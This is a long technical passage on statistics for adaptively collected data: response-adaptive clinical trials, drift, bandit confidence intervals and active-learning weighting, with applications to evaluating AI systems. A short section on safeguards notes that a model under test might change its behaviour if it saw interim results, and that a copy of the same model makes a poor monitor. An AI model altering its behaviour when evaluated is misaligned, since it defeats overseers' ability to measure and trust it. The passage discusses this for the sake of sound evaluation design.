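This argument applies to the developer in the previous section, who stopped testing after 20 clean results. Reports from the stopped runs averaged 6.4 points below the others, although the average over all runs was less than one point too low. The critics are right that comparing stopped studies with the rest exaggerates the bias of the procedure, but someone who reads one of the clean reports still faces an error of five points.

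Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones. The ratio was 0.85, which would make a 20% reduction in risk look like 32%. In their reply to the letters, they accepted that neither comparison was perfect and that the best figure might lie between the two. Even the exaggeration implied by 0.85 is too large for a doctor to ignore when weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects.

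### When conditions drift during the study

Play-the-winner sampling biases each treatment's average because that average covaries with the sample size, even if nothing else changes. A larger error can arise if the patients or their care change during the trial. Suppose a new treatment is useless and 100 patients enrol in each of two periods. The success rate for everyone rises from 40% in the first period to 60% in the second, perhaps because nursing improves. The trial allocates patients 50:50 in the first period, but the new treatment happens to look promising, so the allocation moves to 80:20 in its favour for the second.

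| | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Second period | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Both periods | 68 of 130 (52.3%) | 32 of 70 (45.7%) |

The useless treatment appears 6.6 percentage points better, because 62% of its patients came in the good period and only 29% of the control patients did. The error is the difference between those shares multiplied by the drift:

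$$\left(\tfrac{80}{130} - \tfrac{20}{70}\right) \times 20 = 6.6 \text{ points}.$$

More patients would make a false finding more likely. With 1,000 in each period, the error would still be 6.6 points, but the standard error would fall to about 2.3 points, and an ordinary test would show a significant benefit roughly four times in five. If success had fallen from 60% to 40% instead, the new treatment would have looked 6.6 points worse than the control.

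Comparing patients only within the same period removes the error, since the difference is zero in each. Inverse-probability weighting also works here. Second-period patients count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times if they received the new treatment and 1/0.2 = 5 times if they received the control, first-period patients count twice, and both groups come out at 50%. Either method loses precision. Averaging the two within-period differences gives a variance 28% higher than equal allocation throughout, so the trial would need 28% more patients to be as precise. Proschan and Evans describe a more extreme case, with allocation of 9:1 in the first half of a trial and 1:9 in the second. Comparing patients within each half would then require about 2.8 times as many patients as equal allocation.

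A model that changes during its own evaluation creates the same confounding. Suppose an evaluator compares two ways of instructing a model and sends more tests to whichever is ahead. Halfway through, the developer updates the model, and its success rate rises from 40% to 60% under both instructions. The table applies unchanged, and the favoured instruction looks better only because a larger share of its tests ran after the update. The evaluator therefore needs to record which version produced each result and compare instructions within versions. A developer who has kept the old version can also go back and run the missing tests on it, which no hospital can do.

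### The dispute over response-adaptive randomization

Proschan and Evans advise against response-adaptive randomization. Their main reason is drift, which is common in epidemics, where viruses and standards of care change, and in trials that run for years. They also point out that staff can tell from a long run of assignments to one treatment that it is doing better. A doctor who expects the next patient to receive that treatment might wait to enroll someone who seems suited to it, and the groups would then differ in more than their treatment. Supporters of the method recommend starting with a "burn-in" period of equal allocation, which Tang and colleagues found to reduce the bias, but Proschan and Evans would keep allocation equal for the entire trial.

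One of their examples, the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2, is weaker than it looks. In that trial, 57% of patients on the drug neratinib had HER2-positive tumours, against 28% of control patients, which would be a huge imbalance in an ordinary trial. But I-SPY 2 adapted its allocation separately for each tumour subtype, so such imbalances were inevitable, and its analysis could compare patients within subtypes.

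Robertson and colleagues argue that the method's performance depends heavily on the rule used. An aggressive rule can easily send most patients to the worse treatment by chance, while more cautious rules seldom do, and some lose little or no statistical power. They discuss two ways to deal with drift, analysis within periods and a re-randomization test. The test keeps the patients' outcomes in their original order, which preserves any drift, then reruns the assignment rule many times and counts how often it produces a difference as large as the real one. Wei's p-value of 0.051 for the ECMO trial came from an exact calculation of this type.

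The ethical argument is harder to settle, because giving a larger share of patients the better treatment can mean more failures in total. Suppose that one treatment succeeds in 40% of patients and the other in 20%. A trial that splits 100 patients equally between them would have 70 failures. A trial that gives 80% of its patients the better treatment would need about 138 patients for the same precision, and would have 88 failures. Proschan and Evans cite simulations by Korn and Freidlin in which adaptive trials also had a higher share of successes but more failures in total.

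However, the extra 38 patients need treatment whether or not the trial enrols them. If they received the better treatment after the smaller trial had ended, it would fail for about 23 of them, bringing the total to 93 failures. The adaptive trial has slightly fewer, although the example overstates its advantage because a real trial does not know at the start which treatment to favour. The case for adapting is stronger for rare diseases, where the trial may include a large share of all the patients there will ever be.

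Giovagnoli, in a comment on the review by Robertson and colleagues, finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive. Scott Berry and Proschan compared their opposing views in *A Discussion with Michael Proschan on Response-Adaptive Randomization*, from In the Interim…. The summary of their conversation lists lower efficiency among the possible problems in trials with two arms and, depending on the goal, higher efficiency among the possible benefits in trials with several. The number of arms seems the most useful distinction. With two treatments, equal allocation is usually close to the most precise design, so adapting mostly loses information. With six doses of a drug, adapting can move patients away from doses that are plainly failing and towards the comparison that matters, as long as the control group keeps its share of patients.

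### What regulators ask for

The main international text on adaptive trials is E20, a draft guideline from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on technical standards. ICH endorsed *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) for consultation in June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "Not for implementation". The FDA's own guidance on the subject dates from 2019.

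*ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* describes an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" in response to accumulating data, so a change first thought of after seeing the results does not count as adaptive. The draft also covers control of false positives, sound estimates of the treatment's effect and the integrity of the trial, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*.

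Many adaptive designs are too complicated for a formula to give their error rates, so the FDA's 2019 guidance relies on simulation. Statisticians run the design thousands of times on simulated patients, first with a useless treatment and then with an effective one, to count the false positives and measure the errors in the estimates. The results depend on the scenarios chosen, and a simulation with constant success rates would not reveal the 6.6-point error in the drift example.

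The guidance also restricts who may see the interim comparison, usually to a data monitoring committee whose members are independent of the people running the trial. One such committee advised ending the British ECMO trial in 1995, when the early results clearly favoured ECMO. People outside the committee should not be able to guess the results from the changes they observe. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* repeats the guidance's example of a trial enlarged after an interim analysis, where the hospitals might learn only that enrolment has not yet reached its target.

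Drug companies have objected that adaptive designs appear to need more justification than conventional ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Some extra justification seems reasonable, because adaptive trials can go wrong in many more ways.

### Which safeguards a learning system could follow

Software could follow some of these rules more faithfully than a hospital does. A learning system can fix its selection rule, schedule of interim analyses and stopping boundary before the first test. It can log every item's selection probability and the model version that produced each result, and it can simulate its evaluation plan overnight. But a learned selection rule changes as the system learns, so the plan has to fix the procedure that updates the rule as well as the current rule, with a record that the system cannot edit. EMA's *Overview of comments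 received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* records a similar concern about trial software, with commenters asking for clearer expectations on version control and auditability.

People still have to write the parts of the protocol that require value judgements. Ware's team decided that four deaths on one treatment were enough, a number they could not have derived from a boundary formula. In a test of an AI system, people must decide what counts as a failure, which mix of tasks is the target distribution, and how large an error would matter. They also have to choose the scenarios for the simulations, because the system would omit any source of drift it had not detected.

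Independent monitoring is the hardest safeguard to automate. A program can check whether a result has crossed a boundary, but a second copy of the model under test is a poor monitor because it probably shares the first copy's blind spots. The model under test also shouldn't see interim results, since it might change its behaviour in response, but a system that picks tests adaptively has to see them. If one model does both jobs, someone else needs to draw at least some of the tests at random from the target distribution and keep them out of the model's reach until the end.

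## Confidence intervals and tests for adaptively collected data

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. When earlier results influence which data are collected next, the average's distribution can remain non-normal however long the experiment runs. The interval can therefore be unreliable even after the bias in the average is removed.

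### Why ties cause trouble

In a simple example from *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019), an experimenter splits the first half of the draws equally between two options, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever is ahead. If the options are equally good, chance decides which one leads, so option 1 gets about 70% of all draws in half of the runs and about 30% in the other half, whether a run has a thousand draws or a million. If option 1 were clearly better, it would get close to 70% in almost all long runs.

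The early results determine how many later results are averaged with them, so the average for option 1 follows a mixture of two skewed distributions and does not become normal. The effect on the textbook interval is small here. The interval still contains the true mean in 95% of long runs, but it lies entirely below the mean in 2.8% and entirely above it in 2.2%, instead of 2.5% each.

Confidence intervals cover the true mean less often when a rule checks the data more often. Suppose a rule compares a new option with an established one whose mean is already known. After each fifth of the planned draws, it drops the new option if its average is more than 1.96 standard errors below that mean. If the two options are equally good, the rule drops the new one in about 7% of runs, and the interval misses the true mean in all of those runs. In another 2.5% or so, the final average is too high for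 the interval to include the true mean. Coverage is therefore about 90%, and with enough checks the rule would eventually drop the new option in every run.

Hadad and colleagues simulated three options over up to 100,000 draws, using Thompson sampling with a minimum selection probability. When the options were equal or nearly equal, textbook confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than their stated rate. Zhang, Janson and Murphy, in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, show the same failure of normality with two equally good options and 1,000 draws.

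Near-ties have the same effect as exact ties, which may be rare. In the two-stage example with 1,000 draws and a standard deviation of 1, an option that is better by 0.05 trails at the halfway point in 29% of runs. With 100,000 draws, that option would almost never trail, but one that is better by 0.005 would trail in 29% of runs. So even if intervals are proven to become accurate for each fixed gap as the sample grows, they may still be inaccurate for some gap at every sample size. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for uniform validity, meaning that coverage approaches 95% even for the worst case at each sample size.

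*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* is less strict, and endorses standard tests if each treatment's share of patients settles to a constant between 0 and 1. It suggests ensuring this by keeping the allocation probabilities away from 0 and 1. The condition is sound, but limiting the probabilities does not guarantee it. In the two-stage example, the probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, but the share does not settle to a constant.

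### Standardizing each batch

Many experiments change their allocation only between batches. Zhang, Janson and Murphy proposed a test for such experiments in 2020, and *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) describes it for two batches. The analyst computes the difference between the options within each batch, divides it by that batch's standard error, and adds up the results.

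Suppose each batch has 100 draws with a standard deviation of 1, split 50:50 and then 90:10. The standard errors of the two differences are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{90}+\tfrac{1}{10}} = 0.33.$$

If the measured differences are 0.3 and 0.1, the standardized differences are 1.5 and 0.3. Their sum, divided by $\sqrt2$, is 1.27, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. The corresponding estimate of the difference is 0.225, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.57.

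This works because the first batch can influence the second batch's allocation, but not the distribution of the second batch's standardized difference. If there is no true difference between the options, that distribution is standard normal whether the split is 90:10 or 50:50. The method also removes drift, as the within-period comparison does in clinical trials. However, each batch must contain enough draws of every option for the normal approximation to hold.

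The method loses some information because it gives lopsided and balanced batches equal weight. In the example, if the allocations had been fixed in advance, weighting the two differences by their precision would have reduced the data needed by about 6%. Bibaut and Kallus also report simulations by Hirano and Porter in which the ordinary difference in means was the more powerful test when its threshold was set by simulating its true, non-normal distribution.

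Another repair is to leave the average alone and find its distribution by simulation. For two options that each either succeed or fail, the analyst picks a pair of success rates, reruns the whole selection rule thousands of times with them, and checks whether the real result would be unusual under those rates. The confidence set contains every pair for which it would not be. This is easy to compute for two options, but for five options, a grid with 100 values per option has ten billion combinations.

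### From inverse-probability weights to adaptive weights

Inverse-probability weighting also removes the bias of adaptive sampling if it uses the selection probability at each step. If $e_t$ is the probability of picking the option at step $t$ and $Y_t$ is the result, the estimate is the average of $Y_t/e_t$ over all $T$ steps, counting zero whenever the rule picks something else. This estimate is unbiased because it divides by the fixed number $T$ instead of the random number of times the option is picked.

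Its spread still depends on luck. In the two-stage example, with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a step contributes a variance of $1/e_t$. That is 2 in the first half, and in the second half it is 1.1 if the option is ahead or 10 if it is behind. The average over the whole experiment is then 1.6 or 6, so the standard error is nearly twice as large if the option is behind at the halfway point. Mixing a narrow and a wide distribution produces extreme errors more often than a normal distribution with the same overall spread. The tails get heavier as selection probabilities shrink.

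The augmented estimator reduces the spread by starting from a prediction and weighting only the prediction's error. Let $m_t$ be a prediction of the option's mean from data before step $t$. The score for the step is

$$\Gamma_t = m_t + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{option picked}\}}{e_t}\,(Y_t - m_t),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the rule picks the option and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose that an option succeeds half the time, the model predicts 60%, and the selection probability is 10%. The score is 0.6 when the rule passes the option over, 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6 after a success and 0.6 − 0.6/0.1 = −5.4 after a failure. The average score is

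$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 4.6 - 0.05 \times 5.4 = 0.5,$$

which is correct although the prediction is not. The variance of a score is 2.6, compared with 4.75 without the prediction. A poor prediction costs precision but causes no bias, provided that the model has not seen the result it is predicting.

Even a perfect prediction leaves a variance proportional to $1/e_t$, so the spread of the average still depends on which option got ahead. Hadad and colleagues deal with this by averaging the scores with a second set of weights:

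$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}, \qquad \text{for example } h_t = \sqrt{e_t}.$$

The variance of a weighted score is then proportional to $h_t^2/e_t = 1$, whatever the selection probability. The total variance of the numerator is therefore the same in every run, which restores the condition required by the central limit theorem. The error divided by its estimated standard error approaches a normal distribution, even if the rule's allocation never stabilizes.

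Here are the standard errors for 1,000 draws in the two-stage example, assuming accurate predictions:

| Estimate for option 1 | If it leads at halftime | If it trails at halftime |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Augmented, equal weights | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| Augmented, square-root weights | 0.038 | 0.062 |

The adaptive weights recover most of the precision that inverse-probability weighting loses. They introduce a small bias because the denominator now depends on the results, but this bias disappears as the experiment grows.

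Hadad and colleagues also designed weights that discount unlikely draws more strongly. In their simulations, intervals based on either these weights or the earlier ones had roughly correct coverage, and the new weights gave narrower intervals for the worst option. The augmented estimator with equal weights was unbiased but had much larger errors. The plain average often had the smallest error when one option was clearly better, so the best estimate and the best interval may come from different methods.

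The theory behind these weights requires selection probabilities at step $t$ to stay above $C t^{-\alpha}$, for some positive constant $C$ and some $\alpha$ below 1, not just above zero. Hadad and colleagues used a minimum of $\tfrac13 t^{-0.7}$, which guarantees only about 35 draws in 100,000. When the differences between options were large, the worst option received around 50 draws, and the normal approximation still worked. But bandit algorithms that lose as little reward as possible let the probabilities shrink faster than the theory allows.

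### When the choice depends on the person

A contextual bandit uses information about each case to choose an action. For example, a health app might send exercise reminders to 90% of its younger users but only 10% of its older ones. The variance of a score then depends on which users have low selection probabilities and how much their results vary, so the square root of a single probability no longer cancels it.

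Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, estimate that variance from earlier data and weight each score by the inverse of its estimated standard deviation. Because the earlier data came from earlier selection rules, they reweight that data too. A record whose option had a 50% chance of being selected then, but would have a 10% chance under the current rule, counts for 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The prediction model can be wrong, but its predictions must converge as data accumulate. No option's selection probability may shrink faster than $t^{-1/2}$ for any type of user, which is a stricter limit than in the simpler problem. In tests on 57 public datasets, only their method produced intervals with close to the stated coverage.

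Zhang and colleagues extend square-root weights to many other models, such as logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Their method requires that selection probabilities stay above a fixed positive minimum and, more importantly, that the model is correct. When the model is wrong, Bibaut and Kallus recommend full inverse-probability weights, so that the fitted model at least has the lowest average error it can on the intended population.

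### Confidence sequences

The intervals so far assume the experiment ends at a planned time. A confidence sequence provides an interval after every draw, and the chance that even one of them misses the true value is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

Confidence sequences also remain valid under adaptive sampling. One can picture all of an option's future results as written on a stack of cards before the experiment starts. Each time the selection rule picks the option, the experimenter turns over the next card. The rule affects only how many cards the experimenter turns over, and a confidence sequence is valid at every number of cards. The method works without knowing the selection probabilities, even if the rule is deterministic. It requires a known limit on the results or their variability, and the option must not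 change during the experiment.

One standard formula applies to results between 0 and 1, such as passes and failures. After $n$ draws, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus

$$\frac{\sqrt{(n+100)\,\ln\big(4(n+100)\big)}}{2n}.$$

For an option that succeeds about half the time, the two kinds of interval compare as follows:

| Draws | Fixed-time interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
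| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±18.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.6 points |

A tester who wants a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points needs about 1,000 draws if the sample size is fixed in advance, and about 2,500 with a confidence sequence. A simple way to estimate the difference between two options is to use a 97.5% confidence sequence for each, which widens the interval further.

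A confidence sequence must remain valid under any stopping rule, so it is wider than necessary for an experiment that ran to its planned end. Bibaut and Kallus point out that most of this excess width disappears if the experimenter stops as soon as a well-tuned sequence excludes zero. There are also narrower sequences, which rely on normal approximations and begin only after a minimum number of draws. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) provides both a fixed-time interval and a confidence sequence for the augmented estimator, so an analyst can benefit from that estimator's precision and still stop early.

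The methods differ mainly in what the experimenter must know or control:

| Method | Selection probabilities | Other conditions | Valid when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch by batch | Need not be known | Enough draws of each option in each batch | At the planned end |
| Adaptively weighted | Known, shrinking more slowly than $1/t$ | Options do not change | At the planned end |
| Contextual version | Known, shrinking no faster than $t^{-1/2}$ | Prediction model settles down | At the planned end |
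| Confidence sequence for an average | Need not be known, may be zero | Known limits on results, options do not change | At any time |

An AI system that selects its own tests can easily log its selection probabilities, which makes the methods in the second and third rows usable. Many search programs pick tests deterministically, however, and for those only the confidence sequence is available for each category. It requires the tasks within a category to be random draws.

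### Selection rules that permit ordinary intervals

An experimenter can change the selection rule instead of repairing the analysis. Much of the work since 2025 builds on a condition called stability, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines a rule as stable if the number of draws from each option, divided by some number that could be written down in advance, approaches 1 as the experiment grows. Ordinary averages are then asymptotically normal, so textbook confidence intervals work. The two-stage example is unstable because the number of draws could approach either of two values.

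Thompson sampling is unstable when options tie. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) shows that when two options tie, confidence intervals computed from the algorithm's data contain the true value less often than they should. The paper corrects this by inflating the algorithm's uncertainty about each option by a logarithmic factor, which makes it rely less on small differences between averages. In simulations, coverage returns to the stated level. The change also causes a logarithmic increase in regret, the reward lost compared with always picking the best option.

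Upper-confidence-bound rules can achieve stability because their allowance for uncertainty favours whichever of two equally good options has been drawn less often. But this balancing can be very slow. Suppose results have a standard deviation of 1 and the allowance after $n$ draws of an option is $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, where $T$ is the total number of draws. By a rough calculation, each option's share of 10,000 draws would typically still be about 16 percentage points from one half, and halving that gap would take $10^{16}$ draws. A proof of stability is therefore little guide to an experiment of ordinary length unless simulations back it up.

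Stability also conflicts with maximizing reward. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) finds upper-confidence-bound rules that have the best possible worst-case regret but are unstable. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) proves that no stable rule can attain the optimal rate, at which regret grows like $\sqrt T$. However, a suitable stable rule exceeds that rate only by a power of $\log T$.

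The potential gain is larger in contextual problems. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), an interval valid for every selection rule must be wider by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$ in a linear model with $d$ features over $T$ rounds. For ten features and 10,000 rounds, that expression is nearly 10, although the theory gives the factor only up to a constant. The paper constructs a stable rule that avoids this widening and still earns good rewards. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) studies whether LinUCB, a widely used contextual rule, also supports valid inference. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) weakens the stability requirement, so that the design needs to be stable only in the respects that affect the one quantity of interest.

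Averages are still biased under stable rules. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives the size of the bias in both the averages and the standardized statistics used for tests. The size depends on how much the rule explores.

### The Bayesian objection

Some Bayesians would consider most of this machinery unnecessary. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown success rates, $a_t$ for the option picked at step $t$ and $y_t$ for its result. The probability of the whole record is

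$$\prod_t g_t(a_t \mid \text{past}) \times \prod_t q_\theta(y_t \mid a_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the selection rule and $q_\theta$ the distribution of results. The selection rule uses only past data and does not contain $\theta$. It multiplies the probability of the record by the same number for every possible $\theta$, so it cancels when the analyst compares them. Stopping rules cancel in the same way.

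One tester plans 20 tests and sees one failure, on the last test. Another tests until the first failure, which also comes on test 20. If $p$ is the failure rate, both records have probability $p(1-p)^{19}$. If both testers initially considered all failure rates equally likely, they should now expect a failure rate of 2/22, or 9.1%. An analyst concerned with bias would treat the two records differently, because stopping at the first failure makes the observed failure rate too high on average.

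The cancellation is mathematically correct, and it addresses a reasonable question, namely what to believe given this record, model and prior. If the true rates follow the prior distribution, 95% Bayesian intervals will contain them 95% of the time, whatever rule was used to choose the data. But this argument depends on conditions that a learning system can easily violate.

A Bayesian analysis needs the right model. In the earlier example of a trial with drifting success rates, a Bayesian who assumes constant rates will favour the useless treatment, just as an ordinary analysis does. Adding the time period to the model would fix this, but the analyst has to know that the period matters. Inverse-probability weights removed the error without any model of the drift.

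The record must also include everything the selection depended on. Suppose a developer runs batches of 20 tests, discards every batch with a failure, and reports only the first batch without one. An analyst who treats that batch as the full record would estimate a failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. But by running enough batches, the developer could produce the same record for any system that sometimes passes 20 tests in a row. The selection rule no longer cancels because the probability of keeping a batch depends on the failure rate.

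Finally, the guarantee is an average over the prior, whereas a regulator may want one that holds for each system. *The Perils of Misspecified Priors and Optional Stopping in Multi-Armed Bandits* tests what happens when the true success rates are fixed near 5% instead of being drawn from the prior. With two options, the share of experiments that picked the better one fell from the claimed 95% to 60% as the gap between them shrank from 1 percentage point to 0.05 percentage points. The prior treated all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives a gap that small a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Such failures therefore hardly affect the average, but they are the normal case for someone comparing two nearly identical versions of a product.

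The two approaches can be combined by using a Bayesian model to choose the tests and supply the predictions $m_t$ in the augmented estimator, and using logged selection probabilities and adaptive weights to construct the interval. A bad prior would then widen the interval but would not reduce its coverage in a large experiment.

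## How choosing training examples changes the model that is learned

Confidence intervals like those in the previous section describe a quantity that selection doesn't change, such as an option's success rate. When a model selects its own training examples, its selections also determine which model is learned. This happens in active learning, where unlabelled examples are plentiful but each label costs money.

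Most active learning methods score the unlabelled examples and ask for labels where the score is highest. Uncertainty sampling picks the example whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Van Tulder (2012) describes it in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning* as an early strategy that is still very popular. Disagreement methods compare several versions of the model that all fit the labels so far. Suppose every version gives one scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour, while for a second scan half the versions say 99% and half say 1%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so uncertainty sampling treats the scans alike. A disagreement method picks the second scan because its label will rule out half the versions, whereas the first may simply be ambiguous.

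### Minimizing the wrong average loss

Training is meant to find the model with the lowest average loss on the labelled examples. If the learner has picked unusual examples, a model's average loss on them differs from its average loss on the target distribution, and the two may be lowest for different models.

Suppose a very simple model predicts how long tasks will take and gives the same prediction for every task. Easy tasks take 1 minute, hard tasks take 11, and 90% of real tasks are easy. The prediction with the lowest average squared error in real use is the mean, 2 minutes. If active learning makes half of the training tasks hard, the model will learn to predict 6 minutes, and its average squared error in real use will be 25 instead of 9. Applying the weights from the first section, 1.8 for easy tasks and 0.2 for hard ones, brings the prediction back to 2 minutes.

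A model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones learns to predict 1 minute for the easy tasks and 11 minutes for the hard ones from either training mix, with or without weights. Selection distorts the simple model because it cannot be right about every task, so the training mix determines where it errs. Much of the dispute about weighting is about how closely a neural network resembles the model that can tell the tasks apart.

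Most researchers ignore the bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 widely cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned it and neither corrected for it. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) notes that researchers in its field have not yet explored corrections systematically.

### A cluster that the learner never queries

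A poor choice of examples can do lasting damage. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example with four groups of items along a line:

| Group, from left to right | Share of items | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The learner has to choose a single boundary and label everything to its right as positive. The best boundary lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the left half of group 3, which is 2.5% of all items.

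The learner starts with a few random labels. With ten, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. If they do, the learner places its boundary about halfway between those groups, which is inside group 3, and asks for the label of the item nearest the boundary. Each answer moves the boundary slightly within group 3, so the next query falls there too. The final boundary is in the middle of group 3 and misclassifies all of group 2, an error rate of 5%. More labels never reduce this error, because none of them come from group 2.

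Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy sorts the unlabelled items into a tree of clusters, labels random items within each cluster, and splits the clusters whose labels turn out to be mixed. The random draws keep the estimates for each cluster valid. The method can still do worse than random sampling. Suppose two clusters each hold half the data, and the minority label makes up 5% of the first and 50% of the second. The method sends ten times as many queries to the second cluster, which wastes queries if only the first can be separated further. However, Dasgupta and Hsu show that the resulting labelling is never much worse than the best available one.

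### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, keep the learner's freedom to choose but make the choice random. Items arrive one at a time. For item $x_t$, the learner uses everything it has seen so far to compute a probability $p_t$, then asks for the label with that probability. A labelled item gets the weight $1/p_t$. With $Q_t = 1$ if the learner asked and 0 otherwise, the estimated loss of a candidate model $h$ after $T$ items is

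$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t), y_t).$$

The estimate is correct on average for every candidate fixed in advance. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and $p_t$ never falls below some $p_{\min}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimates for all the candidates in a finite set $H$ are within

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

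of their true losses. The learner therefore eventually finds the best candidate. For 1,000 candidates, 100,000 items and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 1.5 percentage points if the learner labels everything, and 14.6 points if $p_{\min}$ is 10%. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives newer bounds for this method, which also assume a minimum query probability.

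Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose a rule for setting $p_t$. The learner keeps a list of candidates whose estimated loss is close to the lowest so far. For each new item, it sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss that any two of these candidates could have on it. If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the learner requests the label of every item on which two remaining candidates disagree and skips the rest.

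This rule solves the missed-cluster problem. The boundary in group 3 and the best boundary disagree about group 2, so the learner requests labels for items in group 2 until it can discard the worse boundary. But the guarantee is conservative, and with 100 candidate boundaries and $\delta = 5\%$, the learner needs about half a million items before the allowed gap in estimated loss shrinks to the 2.5 points that separate the two boundaries.

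The rule still finds the best candidate even if it gives some items zero probability, which violates positivity. Items on which all the remaining candidates have the same loss cannot affect their ranking, but they do affect the level of the loss. A sample can therefore be good enough for choosing a model but not for measuring its error. For example, if every candidate misclassifies the same 3% of items, the learner never requests their labels, and each candidate's estimated error rate is three percentage points too low.

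Correct weights also cannot restore detail that is missing from the sample. Van Tulder selected examples for a linear classifier, then trained a more flexible one on them. The data consisted of two large clusters and two tiny outer clusters, each with 1% of the items. The tiny clusters were not useful for training the linear classifier, so the sample contained few of their items, and at small sample sizes the flexible classifier did worse than with a random sample. In another of his constructed examples, rare outliers received such large weights that a single one could distort the whole classifier. The error rate was 2.1% with importance-weighted selection, compared with 1.6% with random sampling. Van Tulder found this failure hard to produce on purpose.

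### Drawing from a pool without replacement

Active learning more often starts from a fixed pool of unlabelled items, from which the learner removes one item at a time. The Horvitz-Thompson formula needs the overall probability that each item ends up in the sample. In a pool, that probability depends on how unobserved labels would have changed the learner's choices. But each item's selection probability at the current step is known, and Farquhar and colleagues built their two estimators on these probabilities.

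Let the pool contain $N$ items with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ and average loss $R$. At step $m$ the learner draws item $i_m$ with probability $q_m$ from the items that remain. Weighting the drawn item's loss by $w_m = 1/(Nq_m)$ gives $R$ on average only for the first draw. On that draw, each item contributes $q_1 \times \ell/(Nq_1) = \ell/N$ on average, and these contributions add up to $R$. On the second draw the first item is no longer in the pool, so the average is only $R - \ell_{i_1}/N$. The shortfall grows with every draw.

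The learner already knows the losses of the items it has removed, so it can add them back:

$$a_m = w_m\,\ell_{i_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m}\ell_{i_t}.$$

The first term estimates how much the items still in the pool contribute to $R$, and the second is the exact contribution of those already drawn. Each $a_m$ therefore equals $R$ on average. The plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE, is the mean of $a_1, \dots, a_M$ after $M$ draws.

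In PURE, a loss from an early draw appears again in every later term, so early items count for more. If the learner draws two of four items completely at random, PURE gives the first a weight of 1.25 and the second a weight of 0.75, though there is no good reason to weight them differently.

The levelled version, LURE, removes this imbalance. Multiplying each $a_m$ by a constant $c_m$ keeps the estimate unbiased, provided that the constants are fixed in advance and average 1. The total weight on the item drawn at step $m$ is then $v_m = c_m w_m + \frac1N\sum_{t>m}c_t$. Farquhar and colleagues require this weight to average 1 at every step. The average of $w_m$ is $(N-m+1)/N$, because each of the $N-m+1$ remaining items contributes $q_m/(Nq_m) = 1/N$. The requirement becomes

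$$\frac{N-m+1}{N}\,c_m + \frac1N\sum_{t=m+1}^{M}c_t = 1.$$

Subtracting the equation for step $m+1$ from the one for step $m$ gives $(N-m+1)\,c_m = (N-m-1)\,c_{m+1}$. Working back from the last step leads to

$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)}.$$

Let $u_m$ be the item's chance of selection under a uniform draw, $1/(N-m+1)$, divided by its actual chance $q_m$. Farquhar and colleagues' weight is then

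$$v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)\,u_m}{N-m}.$$

LURE is the mean of $v_m\ell_{i_m}$ over the $M$ draws. If the learner selects points uniformly or labels the whole pool, every weight $v_m$ is 1 and LURE is the plain average of the losses.

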